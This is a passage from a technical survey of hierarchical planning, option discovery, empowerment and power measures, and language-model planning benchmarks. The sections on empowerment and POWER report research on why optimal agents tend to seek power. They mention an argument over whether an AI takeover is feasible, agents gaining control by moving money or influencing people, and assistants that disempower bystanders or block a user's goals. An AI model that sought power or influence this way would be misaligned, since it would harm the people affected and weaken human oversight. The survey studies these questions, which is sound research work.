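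Using more computation to find options can be worthwhile when a planner will face many similar tasks. Suppose learning a set of options takes 10^9 search steps, and the options then save 10^7 steps per task. After 100 tasks, the steps saved equal the steps used for learning. After 1,000 tasks, the planner has saved 9 × 10^9 steps overall.

Options save less computation when the tasks have little in common. Suppose they help with only one task in ten, and slow the planner down by a million steps on each of the other nine because it has more choices to consider. The average saving falls from 10^7 steps per task to 10^5, and the planner needs 10,000 tasks to save as many steps as it took to find the options. If the slowdown is 1.2 million steps instead, the planner never makes up those steps.

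Klissarov and colleagues think the central question about learned hierarchies is whether their benefits outweigh the effort of discovering them, and over what period. They add that a hierarchy that doesn't suit the problem can slow learning or lead to a worse policy.

An agent can also make up for the work of finding abstractions by saving experience rather than computation. Brunskill and Li (2014), in *PAC-inspired Option Discovery in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first formal analysis of how options affect *sample complexity*, a measure of how much experience an agent needs to learn a task. They quantified how much options can reduce sample complexity over a lifetime of tasks, and designed an algorithm that looks for options that minimise the total across those tasks. But Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*,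 point out that theoretical results of this kind rely on near-optimal options, which agents typically don't have in practice.

Finding abstractions can become worthwhile sooner when tasks are harder. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two kinds of option that an agent had learned from other tasks. Neither kind improved learning in tasks with two rooms. The benefits outweighed the drawbacks only as the number of rooms grew, and were largest with five rooms, where the agent without options struggled and only one kind of option led to a positive average return.

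Spreading the computation over many tasks doesn't make the best options easier to find. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* shows that it is also NP-hard to find the smallest set that keeps the *average* number of rounds below a limit. Researchers therefore look for simpler signs that an option will be useful. *Principled Option Learning in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) suggests choosing options that resemble the best solutions to many subtasks. *Learning Reusable Options for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has the agent solve a few tasks first, then looks for options that would have let it solve them with fewer decisions.

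### Rewards for reaching subgoals

Barak and Edelman suggested that the training signal may shrink exponentially with the horizon, and subgoals can prevent this. For example, suppose an agent makes 20 choices in a row, each between two actions, and only one sequence earns a reward. There are 2^20 sequences, so an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts.

Now suppose the agent also gets a reward after every five correct choices. Each group of five choices has 32 possible sequences, so random trial finds the right one after 32 attempts on average. If the agent remembers what worked, it needs about 4 × 32 = 128 attempts to learn the whole sequence:

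| When the agent gets a reward | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Only at the end | 1,048,576 |
| After every 10 correct choices | 2,048 |
| After every 5 correct choices | 128 |
| After every correct choice | 40 |

Choosing these subgoals requires already knowing a good deal about the solution. If every sequence of choices leads to a different state, the agent can be in any of 32 states after five choices, and only one of them is on the right path. An agent that doesn't know which one could reward itself for reaching any of the 32 and learn how to get to each. But it would still have to find the right state at each of the four stages, and there are again about a million combinations (32^4).

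An agent is more likely to find its own subgoals when there are few possible states. Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* on a row of six states. The agent starts in state 2, and the attempt ends when it reaches state 1. It earns a reward of 1 if it has visited state 6 on the way and 0.01 otherwise. Moving left always works, but trying to move right takes the agent left half the time.

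An agent trained with a standard learning method went straight to state 1 and earned 0.01. Kulkarni and colleagues' agent treated every state as a possible subgoal and rewarded itself for reaching the one it had chosen. It learned to aim for states 4, 5 and 6, and earned about 0.13 on average. The best possible average is about 0.21, because even an agent that always tries to move right reaches state 6 only one time in five.

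If each state is described by 30 true-or-false conditions, an agent that treats every state as a possible subgoal has over a billion to consider. Kulkarni and colleagues propose limiting subgoals to statements about objects and the relations between them. They draw on research in child development, which suggests that even infants see the world in terms of objects. Toddlers who want to build a tower seem to set subgoals about which block to put on top of which. If this is right, people start with far fewer candidate subgoals than an agent that has to consider every state.

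### How programs discover subgoals

Many discovery methods look for *bottlenecks*, states that the agent must pass through to get from one part of the problem to another. One measure, *betweenness*, counts the shortest paths between other states that pass through a given state. If a single doorway connects two rooms of 50 cells each, the shortest paths for all 2,500 pairs of cells in different rooms go through it. A signed lease is a similar bottleneck for the shopkeeper, since almost every way of opening a shop requires one.

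Other methods use the *graph Laplacian*, a matrix that records which states are one action apart. Each eigenvector of this matrix gives every state a number. For the two rooms, the non-constant eigenvector that varies most slowly is negative in one room and positive in the other. An *eigenoption*, which Machado and colleagues introduced in 2017, rewards the agent for moving to states with higher numbers, so it leads the agent from the negative room through the doorway and towards the far side of the positive room.

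*Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* (Jinnai, Park and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that finds options to help an agent explore. The options are chosen to reduce the *cover time*, the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every state. In the 41-cell corridor from earlier, a random walk takes about 1,600 steps to get from one end to the other, while an option that goes straight there takes 40. The algorithm adds options between the most distant states, which improved learning in several tasks with sparse rewards.

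These methods need some kind of map of the states and the actions that connect them. An agent can map a few rooms by walking around, but mapping a problem with as many possible states as the shop is much harder. The agent also needs to know something about both sides of a bottleneck to recognise it, and an agent that has never signed a lease has no experience of what comes afterwards.

*End-to-end training* avoids the map by learning the options and the rule for choosing between them together from the task's rewards. The best-known example is the *option-critic* (Bacon and colleagues, 2017). But Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, write that such methods have theoretical problems and tend to fail in practice, often because the options become degenerate. For example, an option might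 shrink to a single step or grow until it performs the whole task. The rewards do little to prevent this, because an agent can follow an optimal policy without any options.

Training on many tasks favors options that the agent can reuse. *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* (2021) adjusts the options' subgoals according to how well they help the agent learn a range of tasks. On new tasks, the resulting options sped up learning more than those from the option-critic.

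### How much of the benefit comes from exploration

Even if a hierarchical agent learns well, it can be hard to tell which part of the hierarchy helped. Nachum and colleagues investigated this with a simulated four-legged robot in four tasks. The robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside to reach its target, and push a block to a target, once in the open and once in a maze.

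The best hierarchical agent had two levels. The upper level chose a target position for the robot every ten steps, and the lower level moved the robot's joints to reach it. Over ten million steps of training, hierarchical agents performed well, while ordinary agents made almost no progress.

The hierarchy might have helped by making it easier to learn from experience or by producing more useful experience. To test which, Nachum and colleagues trained an ordinary agent on a mixture of its own experience and the hierarchical agent's, with 30% coming from the hierarchical agent. The ordinary agent did about as well as the hierarchical one in three of the tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. It did best when it learned from the total reward over three steps instead of one, which doesn't require a hierarchy.

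Nachum and colleagues then tried two ways of exploring without a hierarchy. In one, control switched at random between an agent that practised walking to random positions and an agent that tried to complete the task. In the other, control switched between five agents that all tried to complete the task. Each method matched the hierarchical agent in three of the four tasks, and both usually worked better if the same agent stayed in control for several steps. The researchers concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy in these tasks came from better exploration. A robot that heads for one place for several steps gets further than one that moves at random at every step.

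This weakens the case that an agent needs a hierarchy to learn long tasks, and shows that some of the difficulty of learning them is easier to remove than it first appears. The hierarchical agents had some help, since the researchers chose map positions as the subgoals. The researchers also didn't test whether the robot could reuse its skills in new tasks, which is how an agent would make up for the effort of learning them. Because the agents learned by trial and error without planning ahead, the experiments don't measure how much a hierarchy reduces search.

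### Subgoals inside trained networks

A neural network trained on a task may already contain useful abstractions that another program can extract. In *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition*, Alikhasi and Lelis (2024) split a trained policy network into many smaller policies, turned each into options by repeating it for different numbers of steps, and selected a useful subset. These options helped an agent learn similar tasks faster in two grid worlds where exploration can be difficult.

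Kobayashi and colleagues looked for subgoals in *autoregressive* models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Language models work this way, but these models predicted actions. The tasks took place in a grid world and in a simulation of a four-legged robot, and required the agent to visit coloured locations in a particular order. The method has three stages:

1. The model learns to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents. The recordings contain no rewards and don't identify the subgoals.
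2. The researchers freeze the model and train a second network, the *metacontroller*, to adjust the model's internal activations so that it predicts the experts' actions better. The metacontroller can see the whole recording, but the training penalises it for passing on too much information.
3. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose between these adjustments instead of between individual actions.

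After the first stage, Kobayashi and colleagues could read the expert's current subgoal from the model's activations. In the second stage, the metacontroller learned to keep one adjustment until the expert reached a subgoal, then switch to another. Each adjustment therefore worked much like an option, such as "go to the blue location", with a rule for when to stop.

They tested the method on tasks with longer sequences of subgoals, in orders that hadn't occurred in training. The agent got a reward only if it completed the whole sequence. When the pretrained model chose one action at a time, it succeeded about once in a million attempts, as rarely as the agent making 20 random choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning and an earlier method for discovering options both still failed after a million attempts. The agent that chose between adjustments learned to succeed in most of its attempts.

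Freezing the model was essential. When the researchers trained it together with the metacontroller, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and never again, and the agent's success rate stayed close to zero. The model seems to need to learn to predict actions first, so that its activations represent the subgoals before the metacontroller uses them.

This approach avoids a separate search for the best set of options, because the model learns the subgoals as a by-product of predicting what experts do. But the experts already had to know how to reach those subgoals, and the new tasks only recombined them. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn useful subgoals from others with little extra computation, but not that it could discover subgoals no expert had pursued. Kobayashi and colleagues also urge caution about the size of the improvement, because they designed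 the tasks to be hierarchical and have not yet tested the method on larger models.

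## Skills learned by seeking control over the future

An agent can also learn skills before it has a task or an expert to copy, by looking for ways to control what happens next. The usual measure of this control is *empowerment*, the most information that an agent's actions can carry to the future states it can sense. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it as a goal that could suit any animal or machine. A bacterium that finds sugar, a chimpanzee that gains status and a person who earns money all end up with more options.

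### Counting the futures an agent can choose

Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as a communication channel. The agent "sends" a sequence of n actions and "receives" whatever it senses after the last one. The *mutual information* between the two is the uncertainty about the final reading before we know the actions, minus the uncertainty that remains once we know them. It depends on how often the agent uses each sequence, so empowerment is the maximum over all the ways it could choose:

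empowerment = max over p(actions) of I(actions; later reading).

This maximum is the *capacity* of the channel. If every action has only one outcome, knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the readings. The mutual information is then largest when all the reachable readings are equally likely, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of their number.

Suppose an agent on a grid can sense its own position, and at each step it can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. In the middle of the grid, it can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach only three, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. For an infinite grid, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the number of cells within n steps as 2n² + 2n + 1:

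| Steps | Action sequences | Reachable cells | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 | 7.79 |

Unreliable actions reduce empowerment. An agent that can reliably choose between two doors has 1 bit of empowerment. This falls to 0.53 bits if the agent ends up at the wrong door 10% of the time, and to zero if it does so half the time.

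Empowerment includes only control that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push. Near the box, the agent's five-step empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because it could choose the box's final position as well as its own. If it couldn't sense the box, its empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses an explicit "sensor" to select which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

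### Following empowerment without a long plan

An agent driven by empowerment moves towards states where its empowerment would be higher. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, points out that the agent doesn't have to carry out the mixture of actions that defines the capacity. Klyubin and colleagues found that, in a maze of 100 cells, cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to be close to the rest of the maze. An agent that looked ten steps ahead would therefore tend to move to places that are also useful for longer journeys.

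Klyubin and colleagues suggest a similar rule of thumb for people who don't know what to do, which is to seek status, money and control. An agent that followed such a rule might get around the computational barrier.

But the rule can lead the agent away from power. Suppose it stands in a large room with a long, narrow corridor leading to a much larger hall. In the room it can reach 61 cells within five steps, but in the middle of the corridor it can reach only 11, so its empowerment would fall from 5.93 bits to 3.46. An agent that looks five steps ahead will stay in the room. Similarly, the shopkeeper has fewer options just after she spends her savings to fit out a shop, even if the shop later makes her rich.

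Looking further ahead would solve this, but it takes more computation. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute" and uses an approximation. Counting the reachable states is practical on a grid, but not in a problem with many independent conditions.

### Distinct skills without a reward

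*Variational intrinsic control*, which Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra proposed in 2016, applies the same idea to options. It trains the agent so that the state where an option ends reveals which option the agent chose. *DIAYN*, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", is a related method by Eysenbach and colleagues that uses the states along the way. It works roughly as follows:

1. The program picks a skill number at random, for example from 1 to 8.
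2. The agent acts for a while, using a policy that depends on the number.
3. A second network, the *discriminator*, looks at each state the agent visits and guesses the number.
4. Training rewards the agent for states that make the number easy to guess, and improves the discriminator's guesses.

If the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability q, the reward is log₂ q − log₂ (1/8). The reward is 0 when q is 1/8, the chance level, and 3 bits when q is 1. The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states, so the agent can increase that information without calculating it exactly. But eight skills can carry at most 3 bits, however many states the agent could reach.

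Eysenbach and colleagues reported that simulated robots learned skills such as walking and jumping this way. On some standard tasks, one of the skills performed well even though the robot had never received the task's reward. The researchers also used the skills as a starting point for learning new tasks, and as actions for a higher-level policy when rewards were rare.

However, the skills only have to be distinguishable, so the differences between them can be trivial. In the earlier corridor of 41 cells, an agent earns the full 3 bits whether its eight skills end in cells 17 to 24 or are spread along the whole corridor. An agent in the shopkeeper's office could earn the maximum by learning the eight possible settings of three light switches, without ever learning to sign a lease. Noise sometimes reduces this problem. If the agent often misses its target cell by one or two, neighbouring skills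 become hard to tell apart, so it earns more by spreading them out.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) summarises two later results. METRA (2024) replaced mutual information with a different objective because mutual information didn't reliably produce a useful spread of behaviour. In 2022, Eysenbach and two colleagues proved that skills learned from mutual information don't include the best policy for every reward. But they also proved that these skills are the best starting point if an adversary chooses the reward, under an assumption about how the agent adapts to a new task.

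These methods don't need an external reward, but they don't solve the problem of choosing subgoals. A planner can use the skills to shorten its search only if they happen to lead to states it needs.

### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure control by how well an agent could pursue a range of goals. Each goal is a reward function R, which gives a reward for every state, and V*(s) is the highest expected return from state s under that function. They define

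POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't control. The factor (1−γ)/γ turns the discounted total into an average reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and γ is very close to 1. An agent that can never leave its present state has a POWER of 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With n such states, its POWER is n/(n + 1).

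On a 10-by-10 grid, an agent in a corner and an agent in the middle both have a POWER of about 100/101, because each can walk to the best cell and stay there. Their one-step empowerment differs only because the horizon is so short. Over 18 steps or more, both agents can reach every cell, so each has an empowerment of log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits.

A longer horizon doesn't always remove the disagreement between empowerment and POWER. Suppose an agent has to cross one of two bridges and then settle in one of two villages. In the first version, each bridge leads to a different village. In the second, both bridges lead to both villages. Either way, the agent can reach two states at every horizon, so its empowerment is always 1 bit. But in the second, it can choose the better bridge and the better village independently. With random rewards and γ = 0.5, its POWER is 0.67, compared with 0.62 in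 the first.

Turner and colleagues describe a similar case and conclude that POWER suits Markov decision processes better. They add that one could adjust empowerment to count whole paths instead of final states. The adjusted measure would give 1 bit for the first version, which has two paths, and 2 bits for the second, which has four.

POWER depends heavily on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to be in a state the agent can never leave, that state has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare states across many distributions of goals when they prove that optimal policies tend to seek power in certain environments.

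### Power for an agent that can't find the best policy

Turner and colleagues introduce a version of POWER for bounded agents that replaces the best policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows. They motivate it with the example of someone in a shop full of lottery tickets. In principle she can pick the winning one, but it would be odd to say that she has the power to win.

Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms, each with an astronomically large number of buttons. In the left room, half the buttons lead to one outcome and half to another. In the right room, one button leads to a third outcome, one to a fourth and all the rest to a fifth. Every outcome is permanent. An agent that knows every button has more POWER in the right room, where it can choose from three outcomes:

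| Position | Knows every button | Hasn't found the two rare buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Left room | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Right room | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Before choosing a room | 5/6 | 3/4 |

These figures are again for random rewards between 0 and 1, with γ close to 1. An agent that hasn't found the rare buttons has more power in the left room, although ordinary POWER and empowerment are both higher in the right room.

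Such an agent can gain power by moving to a better state or by learning better policies. A new skill can therefore increase the agent's power even if the agent acquires no resources and the world stays the same. How much the skill adds depends on which goals are included in the average. For example, learning to set light switches adds almost nothing to an agent's power to open a shop.

This version also reflects the computational barrier better, because it measures what an agent can achieve with the policies it can find. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner rejects the argument that complexity theory rules out an AI takeover. He compares it to the claim that Hitler could not have conquered the world because planning his supply lines would have meant solving NP-hard problems efficiently. The comparison does not show whether a particular AI could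 find adequate plans.

### Control over resources and people

An agent can have high empowerment without having much power in the ordinary sense. A robot that can walk to any of 1,024 floor tiles has 10 bits of empowerment, while someone who can only decide whether a city has electricity has 1 bit. POWER with random rewards also ranks the robot higher, at about 0.999 versus 0.67, because random rewards give every state the same chance of being valuable.

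Resources increase both measures when they let an agent reach more states, as the pushable box did. An agent must also stay alive to have any empowerment, since a dead agent's actions all have the same effect. A simulated robot that senses only its own body will learn ways to move, but an agent that can sense its bank balance and people's replies can also increase its empowerment by learning to transfer money or influence what people write. Skills learned this way are therefore oriented towards power to the extent that the agent senses, and can affect, things that matter to people.

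An agent can gain control without reducing the control others have. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents.

### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use empowerment to evaluate agents without writing a test for every goal. They measure *effective empowerment*, or how much an agent's present action reveals about a randomly chosen later state, given the present state. They average this over the states the agent visits under its own policy, so the result reflects what the agent does rather than what it could do, which capacity measures.

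Counting states doesn't work well for text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state. Song and colleagues turn the text into lists of numbers and train networks to score how well a later observation fits the present one, with and without the action as an input. The average difference between the two scores estimates effective empowerment.

Song and colleagues checked the method on small grids and on the Tower of Hanoi with four disks, where they could also calculate empowerment directly. The method's estimates and the directly calculated values had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94. Agents had little empowerment when fixed boxes trapped them between two squares, and the most when they could push the boxes. As the puzzles became harder, effective empowerment fell as a share of the theoretical maximum, and the agents' rewards also fell. Song and colleagues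 also report that empowerment correlated strongly with average task performance in web browsing and tool use.

This makes effective empowerment a promising sign of general ability, but a high score doesn't show that an agent seeks power, because the agents tested were pursuing goals that the researchers had given them. Even a capable agent would score zero if it always took the same action in a given state. The measure works in these tests partly because the goal changes from run to run.

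### Training agents to empower people

The same quantity can serve as a training objective for an assistant if it measures the user's control instead of the agent's. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this to programming assistants, whose suggestions often start well and then implement the wrong function. Its method, Empower, trains the assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment without needing human feedback or knowledge of what the user intends.

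But giving someone more options doesn't necessarily help them get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which a person has four possible goals and three moves, and a robot decides what the person can control. If the robot makes seven switches available but blocks the goals, the person can flip one switch or none at each move, which allows 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. If the robot instead freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal, there are only 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits, because the person can reach one of the four goals at one of the three moves or reach none. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore make the switches available and block every goal.

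Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with *individual power*, a measure by Heitzig and Potham that combines a person's chances of reaching each goal on a list. Individual power favours the second arrangement. POWER with a random reward for every state would favour the switches, at least over a long horizon, because all 128 of their settings would count as potential goals. Averaging over goals therefore protects the person only if the list contains goals that people actually have.

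The measures disagree less in environments not designed to separate them. Across 50,000 randomly generated states, the average rank correlation between empowerment and a score that rises with individual power was 0.58. The simulations made agreement more likely because every outcome was one of the person's possible goals.

An assistant can also disempower other people while empowering its user. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of the generated environments.

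## Language models and the concepts they take from human text

An agent that learns skills by seeking control still has to find out which are useful. People have already worked out many useful steps and written about them. *Language models*, the neural networks behind chatbots, learn from much of that writing by predicting what comes next. If someone asks one how to open a café, it will usually suggest finding premises, getting a licence, hiring staff and buying stock. It can produce this list without trying out thousands of possible subgoals.

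### Phrases that name abstract steps

People have a short phrase for the abstract step "hire staff" because so many of them have needed to do it. DreamCoder stored recurring pieces of code as functions, and ordinary vocabulary seems to grow in a similar way. Texts about hiring also cover what an employer needs beforehand and the usual stages. A language model trained on them therefore gets a candidate subgoal, some of its preconditions and several ways to refine it.

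Using a language model to suggest subgoals greatly reduces the number of candidates, which can exceed a billion with only 30 true-or-false conditions. If the model suggests ten and half are useless, a planner can still test them all quickly.

Most of the work of finding these subgoals happened before the planner existed. People found them by trial and error over many generations, and developers then trained a model on the results. The same model can help with opening a café, planning a wedding or repairing a pump, so developers can spread the computation used for training over a huge number of tasks.

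Text may also help with the problem that ruined the four-step plan for the café. A guide for new owners might warn that some leases forbid cooking. A model that has learned this can generate the more precise step that a sound abstraction would need, "obtain a lease that allows cooking". Someone still has to read a particular lease to find out what it allows. The model's advice is also likely to be worse for tasks that few people have attempted or written about.

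In 2022 Wenlong Huang and colleagues found that language models could break household tasks such as making breakfast into sensible steps without any extra training. But the steps often couldn't be carried out as written in a simulated household, because no available action matched the model's wording. Huang's team therefore replaced each step with the most similar action available.

SayCan, a robot system Google researchers presented the same year, also took the robot's situation into account. It multiplied the language model's score for each skill as a next step by the robot's estimated chance of carrying it out. Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and the model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If no sponge is in sight, the robot's estimated chance of success might be 0.05 for picking one up and 0.9 for finding one. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks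 for a sponge first. In both projects, people had already chosen the actions or skills, and the language model only selected and ordered them.

### Planning problems with scrambled names

A language model might produce a good plan by matching the action names to similar plans, or by working out what the actions do. To test which, researchers change the names but keep the rules. In one version of the blocks world, "pick up" becomes "attack", "clear" becomes "province", "on the table" becomes "planet", "hand empty" becomes "harmony" and "holding" becomes "pain". So an agent can attack an object if province and planet are true of it and there is harmony, after which pain is true of the object. A classical planner uses only the rules, so the new names don't affect it.

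The names made a great difference to how well early language models planned. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 blocks-world problems described in ordinary English. It solved one with misleading names like those above, and none with random names. The paper concluded that the model had probably matched patterns in the wording instead of reasoning about the actions. In *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests, GPT-4 did slightly better, solving 26 of 600 problems with misleading names and 12 with random ones.

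Training a model specifically to plan didn't remove this weakness. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) tested one such model on a scrambled blocks world that it had not seen in training, and none of its plans was valid. The model tended to produce actions from the original blocks world instead of using the new names.

The first large improvement came from *reasoning models*, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested an early one, OpenAI's o1-preview, on 600 problems with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. The model solved 97.8% with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random names. Its score fell quickly on 110 harder blocks-world problems, even with ordinary names.

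In early 2025, using a classical planner still seemed clearly better than having a language model find the plan. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty language models on problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which researchers use to describe actions and goals. Some models could write missing actions for a planning domain, but they were poor at finding plans.

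That changed within about a year. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, compared language models with three classical planners on 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains. The problems were much larger than those in *PlanBench*, with up to 477 blocks in the blocks world and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt per problem and could not use other software. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem, and a separate program checked the language models' plans. For the scrambled version, the researchers replaced every name with a random string:

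| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best language model, matched very strong planners, since Scorpion Maidu and DecStar had each won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. But its lead of 11 problems over Scorpion Maidu depends on the choice of domains. In Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches, Gemini solved 44 of the 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Rovers, where vehicles explore a planet, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Corrêa and colleagues note that language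 models did particularly well in domains with repetitive patterns of actions.

A model can sometimes recognise a familiar problem even when its names are replaced with random ones. Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote out and found that it recognised four of the eight domains from their structure. For example, it identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, even though no name in the problem referred to boxes. But with random names, the model solved only seven fewer problems in the four domains it recognised, and seven fewer in the four it did not. If its success with random names had depended mainly on recognising the domain, its score should have fallen much further in the second group.

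Familiar names seem to save computation. When the names were random, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, yet solved fewer problems. In the blocks world, it often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required stacks, which is the simple method that makes the problem easy for people.

Even when problems use ordinary names, language models use far more computation than classical planners. The planners ran on a single processor core with eight gigabytes of memory and solved many problems within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. In this comparison, the models and planners only had to find a valid plan. Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

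These tests may still understate what a planner can gain from text, because each problem comes with a complete list of actions and conditions. When someone opens a café, a language model can suggest that the lease and the licence might conflict before anyone has formally described either. A classical planner can't account for the conflict until someone puts it in the problem description.

### Language models that write methods and domains

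A language model can also describe the problem and leave the search to a classical planner. This combines the model's general knowledge with a planner that applies the rules exactly, but it works only if the model writes a usable description.

Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, tested this on 2,270 problems from *PlanBench*. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash an English description of the actions, the starting state and the goal. The model then had to produce either an ordinary planning description or one for an HTN planner. The researchers gave it no chance to correct its errors:

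| Result | Ordinary planning | HTN planning |
|---|---|---|
| A program could extract the parts of the description | 33.4% | 39.8% |
| The planner could load the description | 20.3% | 1.3% |
| The planner found a plan | 17.7% | 0.75% |

Only 17 of the 2,270 HTN descriptions led to a plan, and even those plans may be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a method for moving a block to the table leaves out unstacking it, so the planner can finish with a plan that probably won't work.

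The comparison put HTN planning at a disadvantage. The English descriptions explained every action but gave no methods, so the model had to invent them, and many of the problems have little natural hierarchy. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also weaker than the models that later matched classical planners. The results show that information about how people usually divide up a task is not enough to write a correct formal hierarchy, but they are little evidence of how well a newer model would do, especially if it were given the planner's error messages and allowed to try again.

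A planner can also call a language model only when it needs one. When ChatHTN has no method that applies to a task, it prompts ChatGPT to break the task down. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) extends ChatHTN to learn from the answers. If ChatGPT breaks down the task of delivering a parcel from a warehouse in Leeds to an office in York, the extended planner turns the answer into a general method that it can apply to other parcels and cities without calling ChatGPT again. In two test domains, the extended planner made fewer calls to ChatGPT and solved at least as many problems as the original.

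Language models can help an HTN planner without writing any methods. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) had them write *heuristics*, rules that estimate which partial plans are closest to completion. A single configuration, fixed in advance, solved more problems than either of two general-purpose heuristics. Choosing the best model's heuristic for each problem afterwards matched the number of problems solved by PANDA, an established HTN planner, but a planner in real use would not know in advance which heuristic to choose. Using a language model's knowledge this way may still be safer than having it write methods, because a poor heuristic mostly wastes time, while a faulty method can produce a faulty plan.

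### Errors in carrying out a plan

A language model with a good plan can still fail to carry it out. As in the earlier example of learning from late rewards, a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step leaves only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around to find how long a task can be. If the chance of success at each step is p, the chance of completing H steps is p^H. Setting this equal to a target success rate s gives

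H = ln(s)/ln(p).

Small improvements in reliability therefore allow much longer tasks:

| Reliability per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

An agent that corrects its mistakes can get the same benefit. If it makes an error at 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error. The length of task it can complete half the time then rises from about 69 steps to about 693.

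To measure execution separately from planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. It had all the information it needed and no decisions to make. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but the accuracy of its running total fell below 50% within 15 turns.

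The models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because they had to keep track of a longer conversation. Sinha and colleagues found a second cause by inserting wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. Models made more errors when the record contained more of them, even though each new step was no harder. Larger models coped better with long conversations, but earlier errors still affected them. Earlier errors did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer.

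Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and measured how many they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 9,800 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. Those models date from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than running a business. A model also can't recover from a wrong sum in this test, whereas the shopkeeper can phone again if she misdials.

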